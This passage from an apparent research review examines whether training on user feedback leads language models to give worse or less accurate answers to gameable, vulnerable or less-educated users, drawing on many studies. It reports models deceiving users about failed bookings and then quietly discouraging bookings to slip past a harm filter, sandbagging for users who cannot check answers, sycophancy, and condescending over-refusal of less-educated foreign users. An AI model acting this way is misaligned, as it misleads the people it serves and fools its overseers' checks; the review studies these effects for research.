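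Suppose correct answers score 0.8 more than incorrect ones with most users, but 0.8 less with gameable users, who make up 5% of one group and 20% of another. If the model can detect only a user's group, correct answers score 0.72 more on average in the first group and 0.48 more in the second. With β at 2 and 60% correct answers at the start, training raises the share of correct answers to 86% in the first group and 80% in the second. If the model can instead identify each gameable user, those users get 23% correct answers and everyone else gets 88%, so the group averages are 85% and 75%. The gap between the groups is wider, but an audit that changed only a name or a dialect would miss it because the model treats equally gameable people alike whatever their group.

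Gameable users also differ from people who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Gameable users prefer the bad answer, so their reward for quality is negative, while the other group's is close to zero. Williams and colleagues did not train on users who differed in how much they could check.

Some evidence about users with little knowledge comes from prompting instead of training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers towards one of two options. Each customer either disclosed a vulnerability or stated the opposite. Across the nine open-weight models, the instruction led to 10.4 percentage points more exploitation of customers who said they were short of money than of those who stated the opposite, and 6.7 points more for anxious customers. For customers who said they didn't understand such things, it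 led to 3.4 points less.

This is modest evidence against the idea that models readily take advantage of ignorance. However, Jiang and colleagues counted a reply as exploitative only if it used the disclosure as a reason or pressure, so a reply that left out something the customer didn't know would not count.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users in their training experiments, and they concede that the simulation was partly unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed. They argue that a small minority of users who reward bad answers would be enough to produce the effect, and that running the experiment on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. As support, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues on how models mislead human evaluators, but later researchers found errors in that study's code.

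The models were small too, although similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. A larger model might detect subtler cues. But it might also have more thorough safety training and several other sources of reward, which would reduce the influence of user feedback.

Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to target, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general but can't adapt them to individuals. They make an exception for annotators who talk to the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, because those conversations can reveal who is judging.

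*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users made a model give false information to other users. A minority's ratings could change answers for that minority or for everyone, probably depending on whether the conversations contain a cue that identifies the group.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety data into every round of training. This had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets. But it improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

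The second was to have another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy setting, filtering removed most of the openly harmful answers, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

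In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to go. The filter often missed this, although its input included the hidden error and its instructions defined concealing such errors as deception.

Filtering would probably work less well against ordinary differences in answer quality. Encouraging theft is easy to recognise as harmful, but recognising that a short answer omits a useful step requires knowing what a complete answer would contain.

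### Feedback from real users

The best-known case of training on real users' feedback is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

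The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how the model used memory, and included more recent data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

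The new model had generally done well on automated tests, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. None of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy.

OpenAI's account supports the claim that users' approval can reward worse answers, but it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from the effects of the other changes. It also doesn't establish any difference between groups, because OpenAI did not report whether the model flattered some users more than others or whether people who had rewarded flattery got more of it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and introduce more personalisation.

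In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of one feedback signal at Meta. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a reply with a heart, which users did for about 0.1% of replies. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction in training, and randomly assigned each user to one. The version with the most weight received 28% more hearts than the one with none, but its score from a separate reward model for helpfulness fell by 16%. It also said "bye" about four times as often, since users tend to give hearts to friendly farewells.

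Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so hearts alone would only weakly reward accuracy. They split their results by what people used the chatbot for, but not by user group, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model's input included up to ten turns of conversation, which gave it access to cues about who was asking, but Han and colleagues did not test whether it used them.

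In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined feedback from users of Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to do this had an above-average rate of thumbs up. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, this potential was more common when the user seemed vulnerable, for instance because of a mental health crisis.

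Together, these findings suggest that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could reward a model for answering vulnerable people badly. But the findings are correlations, and people in a crisis ask different questions from other users. Sharma and colleagues did not compare how vulnerable and other users rated the same answer.

Some human preference data contain a more direct link between a cue and a rating. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far answers in three datasets agreed with the user. Overall, preferred answers agreed only slightly more, often in cases where the user was right. The preference for agreement was stronger when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. The researchers also tested 14 finished models on written prompts. The models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of prompts that signalled little openness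 to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those that signalled a lot. This fits the incentive argument, but the researchers did not train any of these models on the datasets, so they could not show that the pattern in the data caused the models' behaviour.

### Memory and personal rewards

Memory gives a model more cues about the user. A chatbot that stores facts from earlier conversations may have information about someone's job, schooling and temperament before they ask anything.

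For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then tested how several models gave personal advice with and without a profile drawn from those conversations. The profiles increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. Models also reflected users' political views more, but only when they could infer those views correctly.

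*Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that memory systems make models more sycophantic than the full chat history does, and that much of the increase comes from the step that extracts facts to remember. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a one-paragraph profile of the user increased wrongful agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. A profile of someone else had little effect.

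These increases may not differ much between users. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts cases of sycophancy by how many user profiles trigger it on the same question. At least three-quarters of the profiles triggered it in 57.8% of cases, and a quarter or fewer did in only 5.5%. Most of the harm in that study therefore came from having a profile at all, which is evidence against strong targeting.

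In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy rather than agreement. They asked 15 models about other people's emotions, such as how someone would feel about an unexpected promotion, and varied only the user's profile, which did not affect the correct answers. Six models were significantly more accurate for users with wealth and connections than for disadvantaged users, and one was significantly more accurate for disadvantaged users. DeepSeek-R1, for example, got 81.6% right for advantaged users, 76.6% for disadvantaged users and 84.8% with no profile.

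Fang and colleagues then used preference training to reduce the gap. In each training pair, the preferred answer was correct and treated the user's profile as irrelevant, while the rejected answer was wrong. After training on 500 examples, the advantage for wealthier users fell from 5.5 percentage points to −2.3 in one small model and from 1.7 to 0.4 in another. Both models became somewhat worse at following instructions. The experiment shows that preference training can narrow a gap when the preferred answers are the correct ones, but not what caused the original gap.

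All of these studies add memory to a model that has already been trained. A developer could go further and train on a separate reward for each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this, but acknowledges that a model with detailed knowledge of a user's biases and vulnerabilities could manipulate that person more effectively. Williams and colleagues expect targeting to become a bigger problem if each user has their own version of the model.

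Personal rewards would also remove the protection that a small group gets from pooled feedback. In the earlier example, pooling raised the group's share of correct answers from 69% to 87%. A developer could keep most of this protection by using a common reward for accuracy and completeness and letting personal feedback influence only tone, length and examples.

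## How models infer who is asking, and the gaps found in their answers

Training can teach a model to treat groups of users differently only if the model picks up cues in their conversations about which group they belong to. Williams and colleagues supplied strong cues, such as a written profile that called the user gullible. Most real users reveal much less about themselves, so the size of any gap in answer quality depends partly on how much a model can infer from ordinary conversation.

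### Reading a guess from a model's activity

A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the user's gender, from the activations at one layer. For each possible answer *k*, the probe computes a score

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

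where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. It predicts the answer with the highest score. A probe can only add up weighted numbers, so if it predicts gender well, the activations must already contain information about gender in a fairly simple form.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used probes to test whether three small open-weight models guess a user's group from stereotypes. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. Each simulated user introduced themselves, sometimes stating their age, gender, race or social class, and then asked for advice over six rounds. Some requests mentioned neutral things, such as bread, while others mentioned things that people associate with a group, such as miso soup with Asian users or beer with men. They then added the words "I think the race of this user is" and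 applied a probe to the activations at that point to read the model's guess.

Among users who had not stated their race, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 predicted that 7.4% were Asian when they mentioned only neutral things and 98.8% when they mentioned stereotypically Asian things. For Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When asked directly for the user's race or gender, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian things asked Llama for a story about a festival from their own culture, it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Auditors who only asked the models what they had inferred would have missed this.

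Some guesses persisted even after users stated a different identity, most often with Gemma. For non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group 56–74% of the time and the stated group only 24–39% of the time. Llama mostly retained what users said about themselves, but its probe still predicted the wrong gender in up to 39% of cases.

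Researchers can also use a probe's weights to change the guess. This is called steering, and it means adding a multiple of the weights for one answer to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + N\,w_k$$

When Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models towards the user's stated identity, the models rated that group as the most likely in over 77% of conversations, and in every conversation for many groups. If *N* was too large, the answer contained only the group's name. For users who had not stated an identity, the researchers steered towards "no information", but this worked poorly, and the models' answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Most real users don't state their race or class, so this is where developers would most need the correction to work.

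The experiment measured the models' guesses and the content of their answers, but not how good the answers were. The added sentence also encourages the model to guess about the user, so the probe may detect a guess that the model would not otherwise have made.

### Locating the effect and suppressing it

A model's activations may contain information about a user that the model doesn't use. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, therefore looked for the activity that changes the answer. They used pairs of dialogues on the same topics. In one dialogue of each pair, the user gave hints about their identity, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang "no cap" or playground games. Each dialogue ended with a request for five films. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five open-weight models tested,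 while hints that the user was white did not change any model's recommendations.

The researchers found the layers responsible by activation patching, in which they copied activations from a run on one dialogue into a run on the other and measured how much the output changed. At these layers, a larger difference in activations within a pair usually went with a larger difference in recommendations, with a correlation of up to 0.87.

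They then averaged the differences to get a direction *v*, of length 1, for each kind of cue, and reduced the activations along it:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v \cdot h)\,v$$

An α of 1 removes all activity along that direction. An α of 5, the strongest setting, reverses the activity's sign and makes it four times as strong as it was, so the largest effects come from overcorrecting the signal rather than removing it. At this setting, the share of race-associated films that Qwen3-8B recommended fell by 9 to 13 percentage points, while the same change along a random direction had almost no effect. Telling the model to ignore demographics worked much less well, and sometimes strengthened the cue's effect in another model, Mistral-7B. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points.

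The method sometimes affected more than its target. Removing the gender direction from Mistral cut its recommendations of gender-associated films by 17 points and left those of race-associated films almost unchanged. But in dialogues that hinted at both race and age, removing just one of those directions made Qwen3-8B recommend fewer race-associated and age-associated films. This could be a problem for a developer who wants to stop a model from guessing race but still have it recommend children's films to children.

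Yan and colleagues do not claim that a model first works out who the user is. A model may recommend films about Black culture to someone who mentions Kwanzaa simply because the topic came up. The study measured only which films the models recommended, so it shows that the recommendations changed but not that they got worse.

### How much real conversations reveal

Real conversations contain fewer stereotypes than these synthetic ones, and models infer much less from them. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, gave about 7,500 conversations from PRISM to Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model, and asked it to guess seven facts about each user. The table compares its scores with the scores from always guessing the most common group. The scores are roughly percentages of correct guesses.

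| Fact about the user | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the most common group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the simple rule only for English proficiency and gender. For education, it did no better than picking one of the three levels at random. The researchers also trained probes on two smaller models. Even with only two equally common groups, the best probes scored about 70, compared with 50 for random guessing. The main obstacle may be how little users reveal in one conversation, since the paper cites earlier work in which models inferred personal traits from social media posts almost as well as people did.

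Unreliable guesses about a user's group would greatly reduce a quality gap. Suppose two groups of equal size have rewards for quality of 0.8 and 0.2, but the group cue identifies a user's group correctly only 70% of the time. A reward model that relied on this cue would learn from a mixture of both groups' choices in each case, so its rewards for quality would be 0.61 and 0.37. The language model would also mistake some users for members of the other group. With β at 2 and 60% correct answers at the start, the first group would end up with 81% correct and the second with 78%, a gap of 3 percentage points, compared with 19 if the cue were always right.

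A model does not have to guess a user's background when the user has stated it or a memory feature has stored it. The clearest evidence of lower answer quality comes from these cases.

### Accuracy when a biography comes first

Claude's refusal to answer the villager's question about ovulation came from a larger experiment on answer quality. Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B 1,000 science questions from the SciQ dataset and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They told the models to choose one of the listed answers and ran every test four times. A refusal counted the same as a wrong answer.

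In one part of the experiment, the biographies described the same interests in very similar language and differed only in the user's education and country. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model and questions | No biography | US, more schooling | Iran, more schooling | US, less schooling | Iran, less schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
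| Claude, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Llama, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Claude's science score was about 4 points lower for the American with little schooling and 1 point lower for the well-educated Iranian, but 26 points lower for the Iranian with little schooling. GPT-4 showed no significant difference. Llama's science score fell with every biography, and it fell further for the well-educated American than for the less educated one, so these results don't show that Llama gave worse answers because a user had little schooling. Any irrelevant text before the question may have lowered its score.

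To compare countries, the researchers adapted real biographies of doctoral students to say that the students came from the United States, Iran or China. Claude got 91–93% of the science questions right for the Iranians and about 95% for the others, while GPT-4 and Llama scored nearly the same for all three. With biographies of less educated people, GPT-4's science score fell by 2 to 3 points for all three countries, a statistically significant drop.

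Llama got 89–91% of the science questions right when they followed real biographies of well-educated people, but 67–77% when they followed the AI-written ones in the table. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report no systematic difference between real and AI-written biographies, but the kind of biography clearly mattered for Llama.

All three models also scored significantly lower on TruthfulQA when the biography described a non-native English speaker, and the largest drop was for a non-native speaker with little schooling. For GPT-4 and Llama, the drop for less educated users was significant only on the questions written to elicit misconceptions.

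Claude scored lower partly because it often refused to answer less educated foreign users. When such users were from Iran or Russia, it avoided subjects including nuclear power, anatomy, drugs, Judaism and the September 11 attacks. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in under 1% of its replies to well-educated ones.

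All three models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them.

### A replication that found no effect

Another test from 2024 found no quality gap, although it used two of the same models. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tried to replicate several well-known results about prompts. One was sandbagging, which they describe as a model performing worse for users who seem unable to solve or check a task. They attribute the claim to a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues, who put biographies of "very educated" and "very uneducated" users before TruthfulQA questions.

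Vaugrante and colleagues put similar biographies before 750 reasoning tasks and tested six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B. Average accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point whether the biography described a well-educated or a less educated user, and the drop was not statistically significant. Accuracy was 0.1 points higher for the less educated users. This experiment also measured answer quality, so its result conflicts directly with the gaps in Claude's answers, although its design differed in several ways.

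| | Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Vaugrante and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Science facts and common misconceptions | Common sense, arithmetic, science and logic puzzles |
| Room to reason | Models had to pick an answer | Models could reason first |
| Randomness | Default settings, four runs | Lowest setting |
| Less educated users | American and foreign, some with poor English | American in the example given |

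The choice of users may matter most. In the example Vaugrante and colleagues print, the less educated user is a blues fan from Memphis who left school after third grade, and in the other study Claude's science score dropped by only about 4 points for the less educated American. A test with 750 tasks could easily miss a drop that small in a single model, because chance alone can produce a difference of up to 3.6 points either way if the model gets about 85% of tasks right. Combining six models makes the test more precise but dilutes an effect that exists in only one of them.

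Reasoning before answering may also have helped, because a model that works through a puzzle step by step is less easily swayed by a biography than one that must pick an answer at once. A logic puzzle also gives a model little reason to refuse, unlike a question about weapons or anatomy.

Llama's tone still changed. It began its reply to the man from Memphis with "Shucks! I reckon I can give it a try!", then correctly named Alabama as the first state alphabetically. Together, the two studies suggest that a lack of education alone had little effect on accuracy in these models, while some combinations of traits had a large effect on Claude.

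### Newer models and generated code

Fang and colleagues found quality gaps in DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the gaps did not disappear with the models of 2024. Differences have been smaller in tests of technical work.

Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,055 programming problems in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, each with hidden tests that show whether a program works. The prompt said that the model was assisting a developer and gave one of 18 descriptions of that person, which combined three nationalities, three genders and two levels of experience. The researchers had tried five wordings of the prompt and kept the one that most often led the model to refer to the user's background, so everyday prompts may have weaker effects.

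Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems when it had no description of the developer. It solved fewer with each of the 18 descriptions, by 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points. Only the largest drop, for a junior non-binary developer from India, was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Gemini solved 78 problems only without that description and 40 only with it. The average drop was about 2.2 points for junior developers and 1.1 points for senior ones.

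These differences are in the direction the incentive argument predicts, since a junior developer is less likely to notice a mistake. But the evidence is weak, because all 18 comparisons use the same run without a description as their baseline. If that run happened to go well, every description would appear to make the results worse.

The other model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, scored 3.4 to 5.7 points higher with every description than without one. This result is hard to interpret because the model often ran out of space before it finished. It gave no usable answer to 275 problems without a description, compared with 177 to 228 with one.

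The researchers also calculated a maintainability index, which uses a program's length and structure to estimate how easy it would be to change. Gemini's programs averaged 75.6 without a description and as low as 65.8 with one, and the drop was larger for junior developers. Two of the differences were large by the paper's own scale, although its abstract calls the differences negligible. Gupta and colleagues warn that text in the user's native language, such as explanatory comments, may have lengthened the programs and lowered the index. Gemini also greeted users with phrases such as "Olá" or "Namaste" in most of its replies, which is harmless tailoring.

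### Advice that varies with the user

Other studies leave out the biography, so the model has to infer who the user is from their own words. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a new question to the end of each PRISM conversation. The questions covered medical advice, legal advice, facts about political topics, eligibility for government benefits, and the salary to request for a job. The wording was the same for everyone, and the right answer did not depend on who was asking.

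Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered many of these questions differently for different groups. In some subjects, answers to over half the questions differed significantly between Black and white users or between women and men, where chance alone would produce about 5%. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits. Older users were less likely to be advised to see a doctor, and non-white users got lower salary recommendations than white users.

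The differences did not always disadvantage the same people. Most non-white groups were more likely than white users to get advice to see a doctor, and Llama recommended higher salaries for women than for men. On legal questions, the two models tended to favour opposite groups.

Kearney and colleagues tested the models' answers for consistency, not correctness, so this is evidence that the content changed. If a question about benefits has one right answer, a model that answers yes to some users and no to others must be giving some of them a wrong answer, but the study doesn't show which ones. For medicine and law, the researchers also chose the questions on which each model's answers were least certain. Any gap should be largest on such questions, so the results probably overstate the differences on ordinary ones.

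Neplenbroek and colleagues largely repeated the experiment in 2026 with newer models, including Qwen3.6 27B, and recorded the models' answers instead of their probabilities. Differences between groups were often statistically significant but small. The largest gap in recommended salary between any two groups was 571 dollars, although two individual conversations could lead to salaries 20,000 dollars apart. In the other subjects, any two groups got different answers to at most 2.5 questions out of 50.

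Much of that variation came from what people had discussed. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about job searches or tight budgets. Gemma 3's recommendations for two users who had discussed different topics differed by an average of $1,678 if the users belonged to the same group and $1,681 if they did not. For two users who had discussed the same topic, the average differences were $1,494 and $1,508.

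Topics can still produce differences between groups, because groups tend to discuss different things. Younger people discussed job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. Kearney and colleagues had tested other models on many of the same conversations and found lower recommendations for older people. When the topic causes the difference, the model doesn't need to guess anything about the user, and two people who say the same things get the same advice whatever their group.

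### Opposite results from different cues

The results also depend on how a study signals the user's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* used 14.8 million prompts to ask GPT-5.2 and two small open-weight models for medical, legal and salary advice. The study signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or a stated label, then compared the answers for Black and white users. It treated each model's answers on each subject as a separate case, for nine cases in total.

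In eight of the nine cases, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results. For example, when GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. The results for gender, which the researchers signalled without dialect, also conflicted in eight of nine cases. An audit that used only one cue would have disagreed with most of the other cues about which group did better 32% of the time for race and 23% of the time for gender. The majority of cues isn't necessarily right, and many of the differences were small, but these are high rates of disagreement on such a basic question.

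One reason is that some cues reveal much more than others. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify the user's race, it recognised Black users 99% of the time from a stated label, 10% of the time from dialect, and less than 2% of the time from an earlier conversation. In seven of the nine cases, the race a model inferred helped predict its advice, and did so better than the race the cue was meant to signal.

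Besides giving clues about who is asking, dialect changes the grammar of a question, and an earlier conversation adds length and new topics. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, but dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice. A model can therefore treat speakers of a dialect differently without any measurable guess about their race.

Each of the other studies relied mainly on one kind of cue, so its results may not hold for people who reveal the same identity in another way.

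| Study | How the model learned about the user | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) | Stereotyped interests, sometimes after a stated identity | Guesses about the user and changed content |
| Yan and colleagues | Cultural references and slang | Changed content |
| Kearney and colleagues | An earlier conversation | Changed content |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) | An earlier conversation | Guesses about the user and changed content |
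| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | A stated biography | Answer quality |
| Vaugrante and colleagues | A stated biography | Answer quality |
| Gupta and colleagues | A stated nationality, gender and level of experience | Answer quality |

Claude's refusals are evidence only about users whose biography says they are foreign and have little schooling. A villager who asked about ovulation in halting English, with no biography, might get fewer refusals or none. The replication's finding of no effect likewise applies only to the biographies it used. The small differences found when the cue came from earlier conversations might be larger, or reversed, if the cue were dialect.

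All three studies in the table that measured answer quality stated the user's background outright, while those that used subtler cues measured only guesses or content. Some other research combines subtle cues with graded answers. Zhou and colleagues found that models gave worse writing help when prompts were less fluent, and Kearney and colleagues cite work in which models reasoned less accurately about problems written in African American English. But those studies changed the wording of the request, so a model might do worse because it misread the question and not because of who seemed to be asking. To separate these explanations, researchers could put the dialect or halting English in an earlier message, keep the question the same, and count the correct answers.

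## Whether the gaps come from preference training

Claude and DeepSeek-R1 gave some users worse answers in tests of the finished models. Such tests can't show whether a gap arose in pretraining on text, supervised fine-tuning on demonstration answers, preference training, or the training on automatic checks that often follows.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that preference training causes the gaps, because raters with little expertise probably "give higher ratings to answers that confirm what they believe to be true". The researchers did not test this. Such raters would make the model less accurate for everyone, and would create a gap between groups only if they judged answers to some users' prompts less well than answers to others'.

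### Four explanations

| Explanation | Where the gap should first appear | What should trigger it | What should get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of web text | Pretraining | Simple or halting wording | Detail, polish and perhaps accuracy |
| Misreading of rare dialects | Pretraining | Dialect in the question itself | Accuracy |
| Caution towards users who seem vulnerable | Supervised fine-tuning or preference training | Signs of vulnerability, on sensitive topics | Willingness to answer |
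| Unequal reward for quality | Preference training | Any cue that predicts raters' choices | Whatever raters fail to notice |

A pretrained model continues a text as its writer might have. If simply worded questions on web forums tend to get careless replies, the model will predict a careless reply to a question worded that way, even if it would predict a better one to the same question in polished prose. Zhou and colleagues found that models mirror users' vocabulary and rhetoric, which fits this explanation but would also fit preference training that rewarded models for matching the user.

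A model could answer prompts written in a dialect that is rare in its training data less accurately, even if it made no guess about the user. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that the filters developers apply to pretraining text remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. Elle found that nine pretrained models predicted reasoning problems in this dialect less well than the same problems in standard English. The average difference was 0.56 nats per token, so the models typically gave each word or word fragment a probability about 43% lower.

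In finished models, the dialect lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while artificial typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2. The typing errors made the text about as hard to predict as the dialect did, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the drop. Elle trained no models and could not determine at which stage the difference arose.

Caution best explains why Claude didn't answer the villager's question about ovulation, since its refusals clustered on sensitive subjects. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference training taught the model this caution. If so, raters would have preferred a refusal to a correct answer for certain users. Under the incentive argument, raters would instead have failed to notice which answer was better.

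Several of these explanations could be true of the same model, and preference training could narrow a gap that already existed. In the earlier example of two groups that started with 60% and 50% correct answers, rewarding quality equally for both groups halved the gap. To attribute a gap to preference training, researchers would therefore have to show that the gap widened during that stage.

### Bias about people in the prompt

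Most comparisons between training stages concern bias about people described in a prompt, not the users asking for help. In 2022, for example, Bai and colleagues found that gender biases after preference training closely followed those of the underlying model.

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger effect in a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model. The researchers asked the model whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, and changed only the student's race. After 50 steps of preference training, the model was about 15 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than a white student with the same record. After 800 steps, the difference was 3 points.

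The gap reversed only when the prompt also told the model to ignore race. With that instruction, the gap again started at about 15 points against Black students, closed at around 600 steps, and was 10 points in their favour at 1,000 steps. When the model also reasoned about fairness before answering, the gap closed at about 200 steps. More training may have made the model better at following the instruction, or more inclined to overcorrect.

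The first measurement came after 50 steps of preference training, so the experiment can't show whether the bias existed beforehand. It also doesn't show how the model would have treated a Black student who asked for help, because the person asking was always a professor.

Newer studies can follow bias through every stage of training because some developers now release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), Yahia, Zhou and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence, such as one that called Italians lazy, than to the same sentence with the opposite trait. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, from the Allen Institute for AI, most of this bias appeared in the first 7% of pretraining. The overall level then stayed roughly stable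 through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and training on automatic checks, although some types of bias shifted slightly.

Bias in what a model writes can change more. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four checkpoints of OLMo 3 for stories about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the worker's gender. Supervised fine-tuning multiplied the odds that the worker was a woman by 2.3. Preference training raised those odds by another fifth, and training on automatic checks raised them by about an eighth. The pretrained model's stereotypes about which jobs women do persisted throughout.

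*Monocultural Biases* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a hiring task, where age bias in OLMo 3 worsened during supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed afterwards. In both studies, the demonstrations mattered more than the preference comparisons.

### Prejudice against a dialect

In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues tested models for covert prejudice, which a model shows when dialect implies someone's race but nobody mentions it. They gave each model a text in African American English or standard English and compared the probabilities it gave to words that might describe the speaker. For a trait *t* and *n* pairs of texts with the same meaning, the association score is

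$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t \mid \text{African American English text } i)}{p(t \mid \text{standard English text } i)}$$

A positive score means the model links the trait more strongly with speakers of African American English. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, the models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes when a prompt named African Americans, but made negative judgements when only the dialect suggested race.

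Hofmann and colleagues compared existing models, and those trained on human feedback appeared to have the strongest covert biases, according to *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025). But existing models can differ in much more than whether they had this training. Barnhart and colleagues therefore applied three preference training methods to the pretrained Llama 3 8B, using the same set of comparisons for each. None of the methods changed the model's covert associations much, though its associations with explicitly named racial groups changed more.

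Supervised fine-tuning seemed to make the associations harder to change. Direct preference optimisation shifted the scores for personality traits by an average of 0.175 when the researchers applied it straight to the pretrained model, but by only 0.053 when they fine-tuned the model first. Translating the comparisons into African American English did not remove the overall pattern either. These experiments suggest that preference training leaves covert prejudice largely in place, but they did not test whether the prejudice lowers the quality of answers.

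### Differences between users

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, varied the user's identity by giving OpenAI's models the same requests with different stored user names. They then asked GPT-4o, without telling it which answer belonged to which name, whether each pair of answers would reflect a harmful gender stereotype. To cancel out chance differences, they subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed the stereotype from the rate of pairs that matched it. People's ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's on gender, with a correlation of 0.86.

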